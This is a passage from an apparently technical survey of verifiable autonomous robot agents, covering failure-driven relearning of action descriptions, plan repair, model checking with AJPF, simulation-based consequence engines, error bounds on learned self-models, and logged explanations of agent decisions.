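After each action, the agent logs the action's name, the beliefs that changed during the action, and whether it succeeded, failed or was aborted. In the 2020 proposal, every action has a status: functional at first, suspect when it begins to fail, and deprecated after repeated failures. To decide when to deprecate an action, the agent compares the number of failures in the log with a threshold in the action's description. The log has a fixed length and drops its oldest entry to make room for a new one, so a few failures spread over months never lead the agent to deprecate an action.

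In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents* (2023), Stringer and colleagues define an action as deprecated when its failures exceed the threshold. In their example, however, an action with a threshold of four is deprecated at the fourth failure, and their description of the program agrees with the example. The thesis contains the same mismatch. The calculations below follow the example, so four failures are enough to deprecate an action with a threshold of four.

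All actions share one log, so its length has to suit every action's threshold. The patrol robot makes four moves per lap. If move(0, 1) fails once a lap, its first four failures are entries 1, 5, 9 and 13. A log of 12 entries never holds more than three of these failures, which is too few to reach the threshold, so the agent would keep treating the move's description as correct however many laps it drove. Stringer suggests giving each action its own list, with a length based on its threshold.

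Only failures trigger the check, so the kind of ending matters too. If the failure condition covers only a robot that is still at waypoint 0, as in the earlier example, a diversion to waypoint 3 is logged as an abort, and the agent could repeat it every night without learning anything.

### Choosing the new description

Once an action is deprecated, the agent collects that action's failures from the log and treats each recorded change of beliefs as a candidate for the new postcondition. The oldest failure gets a weight of 1, the next 2, and so on. The agent adds up the weights of identical candidates and adopts the one with the highest total.

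In the published example, a Mars rover tries to drive from waypoint 0 to 1. At first its obstacle avoidance takes it to waypoint 3. Then sand piles up, and the rover ends up back at waypoint 0.

| Failure of move(0, 1) | Change in beliefs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | −at(0), +at(3) | 1 |
| 2 | −at(0), +at(3) | 2 |
| 3 | none | 3 |
| 4 (latest) | none | 4 |

"Arrives at waypoint 3" scores 1 + 2 = 3, and "nothing changes" scores 3 + 4 = 7. The agent therefore adopts the description

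{at(0)} move(0, 1) {}

with an empty postcondition. Each outcome occurred twice, so the order alone decided the result. In a long log, an outcome that fills only about the latest 30 per cent of the failures can outscore one that fills all the rest. That is helpful if the world has changed for good, but less so if the last few failures were accidents.

The agent compares whole sets of belief changes, so the score for a belief that appears in several sets can be divided among them. Stringer and colleagues give the example of a robot that sometimes notices a second robot on arrival. Suppose the first three failures end at waypoint 3, the robot sees the other robot only on the third, and the fourth failure changes nothing. The scores are 3 for "at 3", 3 for "at 3, with a second robot" and 4 for "nothing changes". The agent adopts "nothing changes", although three of the four attempts ended at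 waypoint 3. Scoring each belief separately, as they propose for future work, would give "at 3" a score of 6.

The agent gives no weight to successes. If the log holds 16 arrivals at waypoint 1 and four at waypoint 3, the agent will adopt the description that the move leads to waypoint 3, although that happened in only one run in five. A higher threshold would prevent this but would also delay the response to a real change.

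Stringer considered more powerful learning methods before choosing this one, in which the agent learns only from actions it was going to take anyway. He rejected reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms largely because they try actions whose results nobody knows. A robot arm that experimented this way in a nuclear waste store might knock over a container.

### Patching the plans

The agent now has a corrected description of the failed action, but its plans were written for the old description. It repairs the plans with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from one state to another. The failed action's old precondition becomes the starting state, and its old postcondition becomes the goal. The planner may use any action in the self-model, including the failed one under its new description.

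Suppose all four failures ended at waypoint 3. The planner has to get the robot from 0 to 1, and it knows that move(0, 1) now leads to 3 and that move(3, 1) leads from there to 1. It returns the two moves in that order, and the agent puts them wherever the old move appeared:

```
+!at(1) : {B at(0)} ← move(0,1), move(3,1), +!at(2);
```

The earlier method of Cardoso and colleagues left the failed action out of the search. Keeping it gives the planner one more way to travel. If the action now does nothing, the planner has to find a route without it, such as move(0, 3) followed by move(3, 1). If no such route exists, the plan stays broken.

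Stringer and colleagues tested how much the result depends on spare routes. Their simulated robot planned to visit five waypoints in order, but its first move took it to waypoint 2 instead of 1. They varied the chance that each additional move was available and ran ten trials at each level. With a 10 per cent chance, the agent found a patch in three trials. With a 50 per cent chance it succeeded in nine, and with higher chances in nine or ten. Some patches were long. In one trial the robot went to 2, then 3, then back to 1, and then visited 2 and 3 again as originally planned.

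If someone then clears the obstacle away, the plan would not return to its original form. The researchers expect a wrongly changed description to do little harm, because the agent soon reaches the threshold again and relearns the original. But under the published procedure, the agent would then look for a replacement that achieves the result given in the outgoing description, which was to get from 0 to 3. The shortest is move(0, 3), so the patrol would become move(0, 3) followed by move(3, 1), and the robot would keep detouring around an obstacle that was no longer there.

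### What the simulations showed

Stringer's thesis tests the whole system in three simulated environments. In the first two, the agent has to visit four waypoints and return. One map has four waypoints and the other has nine. In the third, the agent drives from a room through a hallway, photographs an emergency exit, and returns. For each run, a script picked some of the moves at random and changed where they led without telling the agent. There were 50 runs at each level of failure and 1,950 in total. The table shows the average completion rate at three of those levels.

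| Environment | Moves available | 7–10% of moves failing | 50% failing | 100% failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 waypoints | 12 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 9 waypoints | 40 | 96% | 82% | 58% |
| Hallway | 14 | 94% | 32% | 8% |

On the small map, every waypoint connects directly to every other, so the agent can nearly always take another route. On the larger map, the average journey between two waypoints takes 1.47 moves, which gives the agent more chances to encounter a failure. The hallway has a bottleneck because only one move leads to the photography spot and only one leads away from it.

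The agent could complete 99 per cent of routes when every move failed because a failed move on the small map still took the robot to a waypoint, just not the expected one. The agent therefore had a full set of working moves and had to learn where each one led. A robot with a dead motor would have far fewer working moves. In the hallway, the few successes at a 100 per cent failure rate presumably happened because some other move had been redirected to the photography spot.

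The failures were also regular, with each altered move leading to the same wrong place throughout a run. In the scenarios that Stringer works through, the threshold is 1, so the agent learns from a single failure and has nothing to weigh it against. These results are good evidence that the patching works, but they provide little evidence about whether the log and the weights can distinguish a lasting change from a series of chance failures, which is the harder problem for a robot in a busy corridor.

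The thesis reports a 55 per cent average increase in agents completing their missions after failures on every available action. This figure matches the average completion rate in the last column, (99 + 58 + 8) / 3 = 55, so it is an increase only in comparison with agents that complete no missions. Zero is a reasonable guess for an agent without repair when every move is wrong, but the evaluation didn't include one.

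The comparison would look different at lower failure rates, because fewer agents would meet a fault. When one of the 12 moves on the small map failed, agents learned an average of 0.32 new descriptions per run, which suggests that about 16 of the 50 agents met the fault. All 50 finished, but the repair could have helped only those agents.

Patching cost little. The planner needed about 0.07 seconds and 10.5 megabytes to find one patch on either map. For comparison, Stringer had it replan the whole library from scratch:

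| Map | Plans in library | Time for full replanning | Memory for full replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 waypoints | 13 | 0.93–0.97 s | 137 MB |
| 9 waypoints | 41 | 3.0–3.1 s | 429–433 MB |

These totals are almost exactly 13 and 41 times the figures for a single patch. The memory figures therefore look like sums over separate runs of the planner, and a robot that made its plans one after another would not need 430 megabytes at once. The time saving is real and grows with the size of the library.

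### What the agent takes on trust

The agent judges its actions by what it perceives, so a faulty sensor can make it corrupt an accurate self-model. Stringer points out that if a sensor fails, the agent will learn that the action no longer achieves anything. Suppose the patrol robot's position sensor is stuck at waypoint 0. The agent tries each of the three moves out of 0, sees no change, and replaces three correct descriptions with ones in which the moves have no effect. It now has a self-model of a robot that cannot leave waypoint 0, while the real robot is driving around the building.

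The thesis did not test sensor noise, a milder form of the same problem. Stringer had hoped to use a physical robot, but pandemic restrictions prevented this. He expects that when the threshold is reached again, the agent will correct a description spoiled by noise. This seems plausible for occasional errors.

People still have to write the original descriptions and choose the thresholds. The agent learns only postconditions. If move(0, 1) fails whenever the door is shut, the useful correction would be a new precondition, "the door is open", which the present algorithm cannot produce. It also cannot correct a general description, such as the single line that covers all 12 moves. The log records individual moves, such as move(0, 1) and move(1, 2), so the agent would have to work out whether a failure applied to one move or to all of them.

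### What happens to the earlier proofs

The planner guarantees only that, if its action descriptions are true, the patch achieves what the failed action used to achieve. A side effect of the patch can still disable a later step, because the planner takes only the failed action into account. Cardoso and colleagues' test for a safe replacement, described earlier, covers the whole plan.

Suppose the agent replaces move(0, 1) with turn_to(1) and follow(0, 1), which switches on a lamp. If the next step is an infrared photograph that requires the lamp to be off, the agent will reach waypoint 1 but be unable to continue. Stringer and colleagues describe the same problem with abstract actions. They propose using the rest of the plan to work out which effects a patch must have and which it must avoid.

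A patch can pass Cardoso and colleagues' test and still break a proof, because the test checks preconditions along the way and the result at the end, while an "always" property must hold in every state in between. For example, the night round avoids the bedroom at waypoint 3 by going from 0 to 1, then 2, then back to 0, and the earlier proof showed that the agent never orders a move to 3.

Now an obstacle starts diverting move(0, 1) to waypoint 3, in the bedroom. The agent learns this and patches the round with move(0, 1) followed by move(3, 1). The round still reaches waypoints 1 and 2, so the plan still achieves its outcome. But the robot now stops in the bedroom every night, and this is no longer an accident, because the agent's self-model predicts it.

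Running AJPF again on the same property would not reveal the problem, because the agent still never orders a move to 3. What has gone is the assumption that move(0, 1) ends at 1. To catch the error, engineers would have to check a property about the robot's believed position,

□¬B at(3)

and the substitute environment would have to report at(3) after move(0, 1). AJPF would then find the violation on the first lap. Verifying a repaired agent therefore means updating the environment model along with the plans, and sometimes restating the property.

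Some changes to a model don't require a new check. Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) separates learning steps that are certain to preserve particular classes of property from those that call for re-verification. Suppose learning only removes possible steps from the model of the patrol robot's behaviour. Every remaining sequence of steps was already possible, so if the robot never entered the bedroom in the old model, it never does in the new one. But an "eventually" property, such as eventually reaching waypoint 1, can fail, because removing the only move out of waypoint 2 would leave the robot there for good. Adding a step can break either kind of property, by leading into the bedroom or by creating a loop that misses waypoint 1.

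A patch removes one step and adds others, so in general it needs a new check. In Gwendolen even a deletion can add behaviour, because the agent uses the first plan in its list that applies. Without that plan, the agent may use a later one that never ran during verification.

Stringer does not re-verify the patched agents in the thesis, leaves the verification of learned programs to future work, and acknowledges only partly meeting the aim of preserving safety properties during learning and repair. In their 2020 proposal, Stringer and colleagues asked under what conditions they could skip re-verification, and the thesis does not answer that question.

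The main practical obstacle is that AJPF is slow. Stringer and colleagues suggest running it while the robot is idle, which might suit a patrol robot that charges overnight but not one that needs a new route immediately. They also consider verifying the agent in advance, with each move replaced by an unspecified sequence of actions up to some maximum length. If the proof succeeded, the agent could use any patch within that length. But the check has to cover every result an unspecified action could have, including arrival in the bedroom. The property □¬B at(3) would therefore fail, and the method could not approve even a harmless patch.

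The thesis adds a more promising option, which is to verify a set of likely repairs beforehand and let the agent choose among them. For the night round, engineers could approve move(0, 2) followed by move(2, 1) as a substitute for move(0, 1), since this route avoids the bedroom as long as both descriptions are true. The agent could then change its plan quickly and keep its proof. This approach loses some of the flexibility that made learning attractive, because engineers must once again predict what will go wrong.

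### Acting before the failure

The threshold means an agent has to fail, perhaps several times, before it adapts. This is tolerable for a robot that arrives at the wrong waypoint, but Stringer gives the example of a drone whose faulty rotors make it lose an extra 10 metres of height on each flight action. With a threshold of four, it would lose an extra 40 metres before it corrected the description. He considers a controlled stop safer for such machines than an attempt to learn.

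In Alan White's CAMP-BDI (Capability Aware, Maintaining Plans), the agent instead anticipates failures and changes its plans to avoid them. Suppose the description of move(0, 1) requires an open door, and the patrol robot learns at waypoint 2 that the door is locked. A CAMP-BDI agent can change its route before it reaches the door, whereas Stringer's agent would keep driving up to the door until it had recorded enough failures.

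Anticipation, however, relies on the self-model's descriptions, which may be wrong. If the self-model doesn't mention the door, the agent can't foresee the problem and has to learn from failure. The two approaches would therefore work well together. Neither avoids the problem of proofs, because a plan the agent changes early is no more verified than one it changes late.

### Questioning an agent that has changed

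An agent's own log is a poor basis for an outside check, because it covers only the actions the agent happened to take and depends on the agent's sensors. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes how an assessor can find out what has changed in an agent. The assessor starts with a model that used to describe the agent correctly, observes some of the agent's current behaviour, and then puts selected queries to the agent to find where the model no longer fits.

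The old model saves work because most of it is usually still true. Suppose one of the patrol robot's 12 moves has changed, and the assessor can ask where the robot would end up after a given series of moves. Testing the moves one at a time could take 11 queries. The assessor can instead ask about a route that uses half of the suspect moves, then compare the answer with the old model's prediction to learn which half contains the changed move. Repeating this finds the move in about four queries, provided that no later move hides the error by bringing the robot back to the expected place.

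The answers must come from the agent's real behaviour or an accurate simulation of it. If the patrol agent looks up its action descriptions instead, it will answer that move(0, 1) leads to waypoint 1, and the assessor will find no change.

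## Can a robot's simulation of itself be verified?

Engineers can verify how a robot chooses between the outcomes it has simulated. The published proofs about such robots take the simulated outcomes as given, so the accuracy of the simulation needs separate evidence.

Like the description of move(0, 1), a simulation predicts the result of an action, but it calculates the result instead of looking it up. The robot runs a copy of its controller in a copy of its surroundings and records where the simulated robot ends up. It can therefore predict results that no programmer wrote down, such as bumping into a person crossing its path. But the simulation can also be wrong about more things, including the robot's speed, the person's route and the position of the walls.

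### Trying actions out in advance

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the component that does this a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can also work without it. Twice a second, it goes through four steps:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. For each available action, a simulator runs the robot, the other people or robots, and the surroundings ten seconds into the future.
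3. An evaluator gives each outcome a danger score.
4. A set of rules compares the scores, and the engine passes the result to the controller, which selects an action.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing gave 300 seconds of simulation, enough to try 30 actions.

In the main example, a robot and a person are near a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a collision at low speed, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

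| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rules select the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise they select the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the robot moves ahead and to the right, risking a collision, because the person would fall if it did anything else.

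### Rescues and corridors

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One ran the consequence engine and another stood in for the person. The "hole" was a 60-centimetre square that only the first robot could sense. On its own, the first robot always avoided the hole. When the stand-in headed for the hole, the first robot always intercepted it and turned it aside.

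When two stand-ins were in danger at once, the robot saved at least one in about 58 per cent of 33 runs, and both in 9 per cent. In one of the failures, it tried to save both and reached neither. The researchers attribute the successes to small random differences in starting time and position, which sometimes led the engine to detect one danger first and so broke the tie.

The group later used small humanoid NAO robots to repeat the rescue of a single stand-in. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, shows five trials and calls the intervention reliable. Five trials are too few to establish that, since a robot that succeeded only 55 per cent of the time would succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

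The corridor experiments in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) give better evidence. An e-puck robot crossed a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide while five others drove around in it. The researchers counted the robot as in danger whenever another came within 22 centimetres. In a comparison version, the same robot drove straight for the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something close. The researchers ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times entirely in simulation.

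| Average per run | Without the engine | With the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Time in danger, real robots | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Time in danger, simulated robots | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance, real robots | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Duration, real robots | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

The engine made the robot much safer but also made its trip longer and slower. Winfield wrote in a later summary that the danger fell to zero, but the real robots still spent 2 per cent of their time in danger.

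The 2.0 per cent figure is almost six times the 0.35 per cent for the simulated robots. Blum and colleagues explain that in the simulated runs, the same simulator produced both the robot's predictions and the events it predicted, so the two matched almost perfectly. They also discarded the 10 to 20 per cent of simulated runs in which a simulator fault left a robot stuck on a wall. The difference between the two figures gives a rough idea of the effect of an imperfect model.

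They also measured the prediction error directly, by recording six robots for 489 seconds and comparing their paths with the simulator's forecasts. Relative to the distance travelled, the typical error grew steadily as the forecasts extended further ahead. The main cause was probably the tracking system, whose coordinates were about 3 degrees out of line with the arena. Over one metre, that shifts a forecast sideways by about 5 centimetres, nearly a quarter of the safety distance. So a simulation can describe the robot's body accurately and still make bad predictions if it starts from bad measurements.

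Simulating too far ahead can also leave the robot with no safe action to choose, because almost every action eventually leads to some danger. Blum and colleagues limited each forecast to between 7.5 and 15 seconds.

The simulation also assumes that other robots will not react to the robot running it. In an experiment Winfield describes, two robots with consequence engines approached each other, and each predicted that the other would keep going straight. They passed without trouble in four runs out of five. In the other run, both turned into each other's path at the same moment, as pedestrians sometimes do, and needed a few more moves to get past.

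### What the proofs cover

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine so that they could check it with AJPF. The original engine, which ran on the e-pucks, added up weighted scores for each action. The rebuilt engine first keeps the actions that do least harm to humans, then, from those, the ones that do least harm to the robot. The proofs therefore apply to the cleaner, rebuilt design, not to the one that ran on the e-pucks.

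The researchers first placed the engine in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk towards it. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to that human, it never came to believe that the human had fallen in. AJPF could not prove that no human ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human.

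A second model checker, PRISM, calculated that one human never fell and that the other fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot therefore saved both in about 28 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for the e-pucks. Dennis and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the crude grid, on which the robot could reach any square in one step. PRISM's figure applies to that grid and does not predict how a real robot would perform.

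Next they removed the grid and checked only how the engine chooses among four unnamed actions. For each action, the substitute environment could report any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot in the hole, and the human or the robot in a collision. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible reports per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations across the four actions. AJPF proved that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole, it predicts the same outcome for every other action.

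Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), brought the proof closer to a working robot. They wrote the decision rules for a NAO robot in a restricted form of Python, the language of its other software, and a translator turned the rules into a model for AJPF. This is the robot behind the check of Asimov's third law that Dennis and Fisher describe. It compares tasks in a fixed order:

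1. How close does the task leave the human to danger?
2. If a human has given an order, how close does the task bring the robot to its objective?
3. How close does the task leave the robot to danger?
4. How long would the robot wait at the meeting point, or how far would it have to walk?

A later question matters only if the earlier ones end in a tie. Any two distances beyond a threshold count as a tie, so in most of the trials the robot treated a human 1.6 metres from danger and one 5 metres away as equally safe.

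In one trial, the human's stand-in walked towards a dangerous object. The robot considered five tasks: going to either of two objects, or to one of three points on the stand-in's path. Only the two nearest points on the path would keep the stand-in far enough from danger. Nobody had given an order, so the robot chose the one that would keep the robot further from danger. It intercepted the stand-in, but from the side, because the simulated walking times were wrong. The robot corrected for this by making new forecasts about once a second.

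The first property that Bremner and colleagues checked corresponds to Asimov's first law, that a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm:

□(B current_plan(task1) ⇒ ¬P(task1 ≺hd task2))

Here P marks a result calculated by the Python program, and "hd" stands for the human's distance from danger. The formula means that whenever the robot has settled on task 1, the program has not calculated that task 1 leaves the human in significantly more danger than task 2 would. This reading follows the paper's formal definition, in which task1 ≺hd task2 means that task 1 leaves the human closer to danger. Elsewhere the paper explains the same symbol as "task 1 is preferable", which would make the formula forbid the robot to choose the safer task.

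AJPF needed 43 seconds and 1,192 states for two tasks, but with three it had not finished after a week, when the researchers stopped it. The substitute environment supplied every combination of comparisons, including impossible ones in which task 1 is safer than task 2, task 2 is safer than task 3, and task 3 is safer than task 1. The robot selects no task when the comparisons form a circle like this. Bremner and colleagues therefore assumed that the comparisons are always consistent, and AJPF then proved the property in about 64 hours, after exploring 1.7 million states.

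The assumption is reasonable, because treating all distances beyond 1.5 metres as equal amounts to replacing each with 1.5, and numbers cannot be ordered in a circle, each smaller than the next. The researchers' statement that checking three tasks is enough is less certain, because the robot in the trial was choosing among five. The property compares only two tasks at a time, so the result probably carries over, but AJPF did not check the five-task case.

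### A correct choice that does harm

In both proofs, the substitute environment supplies made-up simulated outcomes, so the choice is correct for any forecasts, including false ones. It would still count as correct if the simulation assumed that the person near the hole would keep going straight, when she had seen the hole and was about to walk around it.

| Robot's action | Predicted score for the person | True score for the person |
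|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 10 | 0 |
| Ahead | 10 | 0 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 10 | 0 |

The robot moves ahead and to the right, as the verified rules require, and knocks into someone who was in no danger. Any other action would have left her unharmed.

An error about the robot itself can be just as harmful. Suppose a person will reach a meeting point in 50 seconds, and the robot has 1.8 metres to walk. Its simulation uses a speed of 4 centimetres per second and predicts that it will arrive in 45 seconds. But a worn joint has slowed the robot to 3 centimetres per second, so it will need 60. Each new forecast starts from the robot's actual position but still uses the wrong speed, so the simulation doesn't predict a late arrival until about 20 seconds have passed. By then, it may also be too late to reach a meeting point further along the path, which the robot could have reached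 by heading there from the start.

A limit on the prediction error would turn the proof about choices into one about outcomes. Write h(a) for the harm that action a would really do, and ĥ(a) for the predicted harm. The verified rule selects an action a for which ĥ(a) ≤ ĥ(b), whatever the alternative b. If no prediction is wrong by more than ε, then

h(a) ≤ ĥ(a) + ε ≤ ĥ(b) + ε ≤ h(b) + 2ε

The selected action is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. If the simulation predicts distances to within 5 centimetres, the robot leaves the person at most 10 centimetres closer to danger than necessary. In the table above, three predictions are wrong by 10, so the bound is 20 points, which is too loose to rule out any action.

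The formula covers only the first item in the ranking. If one task leaves the human 1.49 metres from danger and another leaves them 1.51 metres away, an error of 2 centimetres can determine whether the two tie, and so whether the robot considers an order at all.

### Robots that learn their own bodies

People wrote the simulators in these experiments by hand, and a hand-written simulator still models a joint as healthy after it has worn. A robot that learns its self-model from its own movements can correct the model. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson demonstrated this in 2006 with a four-legged robot shaped like a starfish. As Blum and colleagues describe it, the robot used an internal simulation to model its own body and work out how to walk. After physical damage, it learned a model of its changed body and produced a new gait. Winfield and colleagues point out that the model covered only the robot,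 not its surroundings. Such a model can predict how the body moves when a leg swings, but not whether the leg will hit a wall.

Blum and colleagues also describe a humanoid robot that Schillaci and others worked with, which learned two kinds of model by making exploratory movements. A forward model predicts what the sensors will register after a motor command, and an inverse model supplies the command for a desired result. The robot used these models to reach for objects and handle tools. In 2018 Blum and colleagues judged that learned models could not yet match the detail and precision of their hand-written simulator.

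For verification, the forward model matters most, because it makes the predictions to which ε applies. It is often a neural network, and engineers can prove some facts about a network without running it on every input. Take a very small one that predicts how many centimetres a robot rolls in one second when its motor command is u, a number between 0 and 1:

f(u) = 120 · max(0, u) − 60 · max(0, u − 0.5)

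Each "max" is either zero or a straight line, so the network consists of straight pieces, in this case two that meet at u = 0.5. Each piece is highest at one of its ends, so a verifier only has to check f(0) = 0, f(0.5) = 60 and f(1) = 90. This proves the network never predicts more than 90 centimetres. A network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of pieces, so verifiers for large networks often calculate looser limits instead of the exact maximum.

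The theorem applies only to the network's predictions. If the robot rolls 105 centimetres on a slope, the theorem is still true, but the robot may hit something. Putting a limit on the prediction error requires measurements of the real robot and an assumption about how it behaves between them.

Suppose engineers try 51 evenly spaced commands, 0.02 apart, and every prediction is correct to within 1 centimetre. Any other command is at most 0.01 away from one they tried. The verifier can prove that the network's prediction changes by at most 120 centimetres per unit of u. If the engineers also know from the motor's design that the real distance changes by at most 150, the error for any command is at most

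1 + (120 + 150) × 0.01 = 3.7 centimetres

This guarantee covers every command and supplies the ε that the proof about choices needs. It holds only for the floor, battery charge and wheel condition at the time of the tests. The method also quickly becomes impractical as the number of independently controlled parts grows. At the same spacing, two independent wheels would need 51² = 2,601 tests, and a walking robot with 12 joints would need about 3 × 10²⁰.

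### Why a low average error is not enough

For more complicated bodies, engineers can test a random sample of movements. If 300 independent tests produce no error above 3.7 centimetres, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that larger errors occur in at most about 1 per cent of such movements. For n tests without a failure, this limit is roughly 3/n. The model must not have been trained on the movements used in the tests.

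A robot's simulation of itself can have a small average error and still be dangerously wrong about some movements. Suppose that in 1,000 movements, 990 predictions are wrong by 1 millimetre and ten by 20 centimetres. The average error is about 3 millimetres, but a robot that relies on these predictions to stay 5 centimetres away from people could hit someone on any of those ten movements. The large errors may also have a common cause. If they all occur when an arm is fully stretched, a robot whose job is to reach a high shelf will make them regularly.

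A limit on the failure rate has a related weakness. A robot with a consequence engine simulates many actions and picks the one that looks best, and an action can look best because the model is wrong about it. If each prediction has a 1 per cent chance of making a harmful action look like the safest one, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error among 30 actions is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. The engineers would have to test the actions that the robot actually selects, and test again whenever its selection rules change.

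Damage removes the basis for both kinds of guarantee. After a robot loses part of a leg, the earlier tests no longer apply to its body, and the relearned model has not yet been tested. If the robot then makes twenty test movements without a large error, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the same level of confidence. Until it has done more tests, the robot could keep to movements close to those it has just tried, and stay further from people than it did before the damage.

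## Do an agent's explanations give its real reasons?

Engineers can check an agent's prediction against what happens next, but they can check its explanation of a past decision only against a record of how it made that decision. Symbolic agents can keep such a record and build their explanations from it. A language model usually writes a new explanation when asked, and that explanation may have little to do with what caused the action.

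### The "why did you do that?" button

A Gwendolen intention shows which event led to each deed, but not which belief allowed the agent to choose its plan. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, added this information with software that logs the important events in the agent's reasoning as numbered steps. These events include creating an intention, finding a guard to be true, selecting a plan and executing an action. Saving the agent's whole state at every step would slow the agent down, so the log stores only enough to reconstruct that state later.

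Suppose the patrol robot is waiting at waypoint 0 when its sensors report two things at once. The battery is low, and someone has pressed a button to request an inspection at waypoint 3, where the charger also is. The agent has a plan for each:

```
1  +battery(low) : {B at(0)} ← beep, move(0,3), charge;
2  +requested(3) : {B at(0)} ← test(camera), move(0,3), photograph(3);
```

The agent gives each plan its own intention and works on the two intentions in turn, so their events alternate in the log. The table leaves out steps that record only routine details, such as which intention came next.

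| Step | Intention | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Perception creates an intention to add the belief battery(low) |
| 6 | 3 | The new belief battery(low) creates an intention to respond to it |
| 10 | 4 | The new belief requested(3) creates an intention to respond to it |
| 12 | 3 | The guard of plan 1 is true |
| 14 | 3 | The agent selects plan 1 |
| 15 | 3 | The robot beeps |
| 19 | 4 | The agent selects plan 2 |
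| 20 | 4 | The robot tests its camera |
| 24 | 3 | The robot moves from 0 to 3 |

An operator asks why the robot went to waypoint 3. The program starts at step 24, which belongs to intention 3, and searches backwards for the step where the agent selected a plan in that intention containing the move. It finds plan 1, selected at step 14. The agent selected it because the plan's guard was true (step 12) and the belief that the battery was low had triggered the plan (step 6).

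By default the answer stops there. In ordinary language, the answer is that the robot moved because it had selected a plan containing the move, and it selected that plan because it believed it was at waypoint 0 and had just learned that its battery was low. An operator can click on the belief about the battery to trace it back to the perception at step 1.

The program needs the intention numbers to identify the right reason. The last plan selected before the move was plan 2, which also contains move(0, 3), so a program that ignored the numbers would wrongly give the inspection as the reason for the move.

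If the logging code is correct, the agent's design guarantees that the logged reason is the one that led to the action. The interpreter executed the move because plan 1 had put that move on intention 3. It logged the selection of plan 1 at the time, so nobody has to infer the reason afterwards.

The log can therefore identify the robot's reason in a case where the test of removing a reason fails. The robot would have gone to waypoint 3 for the inspection even without the low battery, but the log shows that it went because of the battery plan. This explanation does not tell the operator that the robot would have made the trip even if the battery had been charged beforehand. That would require an account of what the agent would have done otherwise, and Koeman and colleagues left "why not" questions to later work.

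### From the log to an answer

Few operators want to read terms such as +battery(low), so programmers supply a dictionary that translates them into phrases. In Koeman and colleagues' example, "state(X)" becomes "the robot is in state X". The agent doesn't use the dictionary to make decisions, so a proof about those decisions does not cover it. If someone entered "the battery is faulty" for battery(low), operators might order a new battery even though the agent was behaving correctly.

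A short answer also has to leave things out. Koeman and colleagues don't mention that the earlier steps of a plan succeeded, because they think most users would not count this as part of an explanation. Their rule for explaining why the agent chose a plan gives the plan's trigger and guard, but not the other plans that could have handled the same event. Gwendolen normally takes the first such plan in the programmer's list, so the order of the list can determine what the robot does without appearing in the answer.

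The answer can also be faithful but false, for example if the battery gauge is stuck at "low". Clicking back to step 1 would show only that the belief came from perception.

Koeman and colleagues tried the system on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route based on wind speed, wind direction and risk tolerance. The program's developers said the explanations would be useful to its operators. This is encouraging, but the developers already knew how the program worked, and the researchers had not yet tested the explanations formally or with operators.

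### Keeping the evidence behind a belief

An investigator needs the readings behind the belief to find out whether the battery was low. In 2017 Winfield and Jirotka argued for an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots. A recording of the raw pictures from the patrol robot's frozen camera would show the same image again and again. The agent's own log would hold only the beliefs drawn from those pictures, and those beliefs would look normal.

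Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, compare their design to the ethical black box. Their design gives a robot a "Central Executive" made up of a BDI agent that makes decisions and an Explainer that answers questions about them. All the robot's information passes through the Central Executive, except that other components may communicate directly if the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time.

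The Explainer stores raw sensor data alongside the beliefs the agent drew from them. In one example, a rover patrolling a store of nuclear waste turns away from waypoint B and goes to waypoint C because it believes an obstacle blocks the route to B. The Explainer could name the obstacle and show the operator a picture of it. If the picture shows only a shadow on the floor, the operator can see that the rover's real reason for turning away was a false belief.

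The rover's suggested answer adds that it is not supposed to collide with obstacles. This may be true, but it is the rover's reason only if the rover stores that rule and uses it to choose the plan. If the plan is only "when there is an obstacle, go to C", the log contains the obstacle and the choice of C, but not the rule about collisions, which only the programmer had in mind.

The design also covers questions about the future. An inspector might ask why the rover cannot go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum of waste. The Explainer would pass the instruction to go there to the agent as a "dry run", in which the agent reasons about the instruction without moving the rover. The Explainer would then report what prevented the move. This would let an inspector test a safety rule without putting the rover next to a drum.

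A dry run covers one instruction under the agent's current beliefs, whereas a model checker can cover all the beliefs that its substitute environment supplies. The dry run's answer applies to a real instruction only if the agent reasons the same way in both cases. A programmer who adds a separate routine for dry runs would have to keep it consistent with the routine for real instructions.

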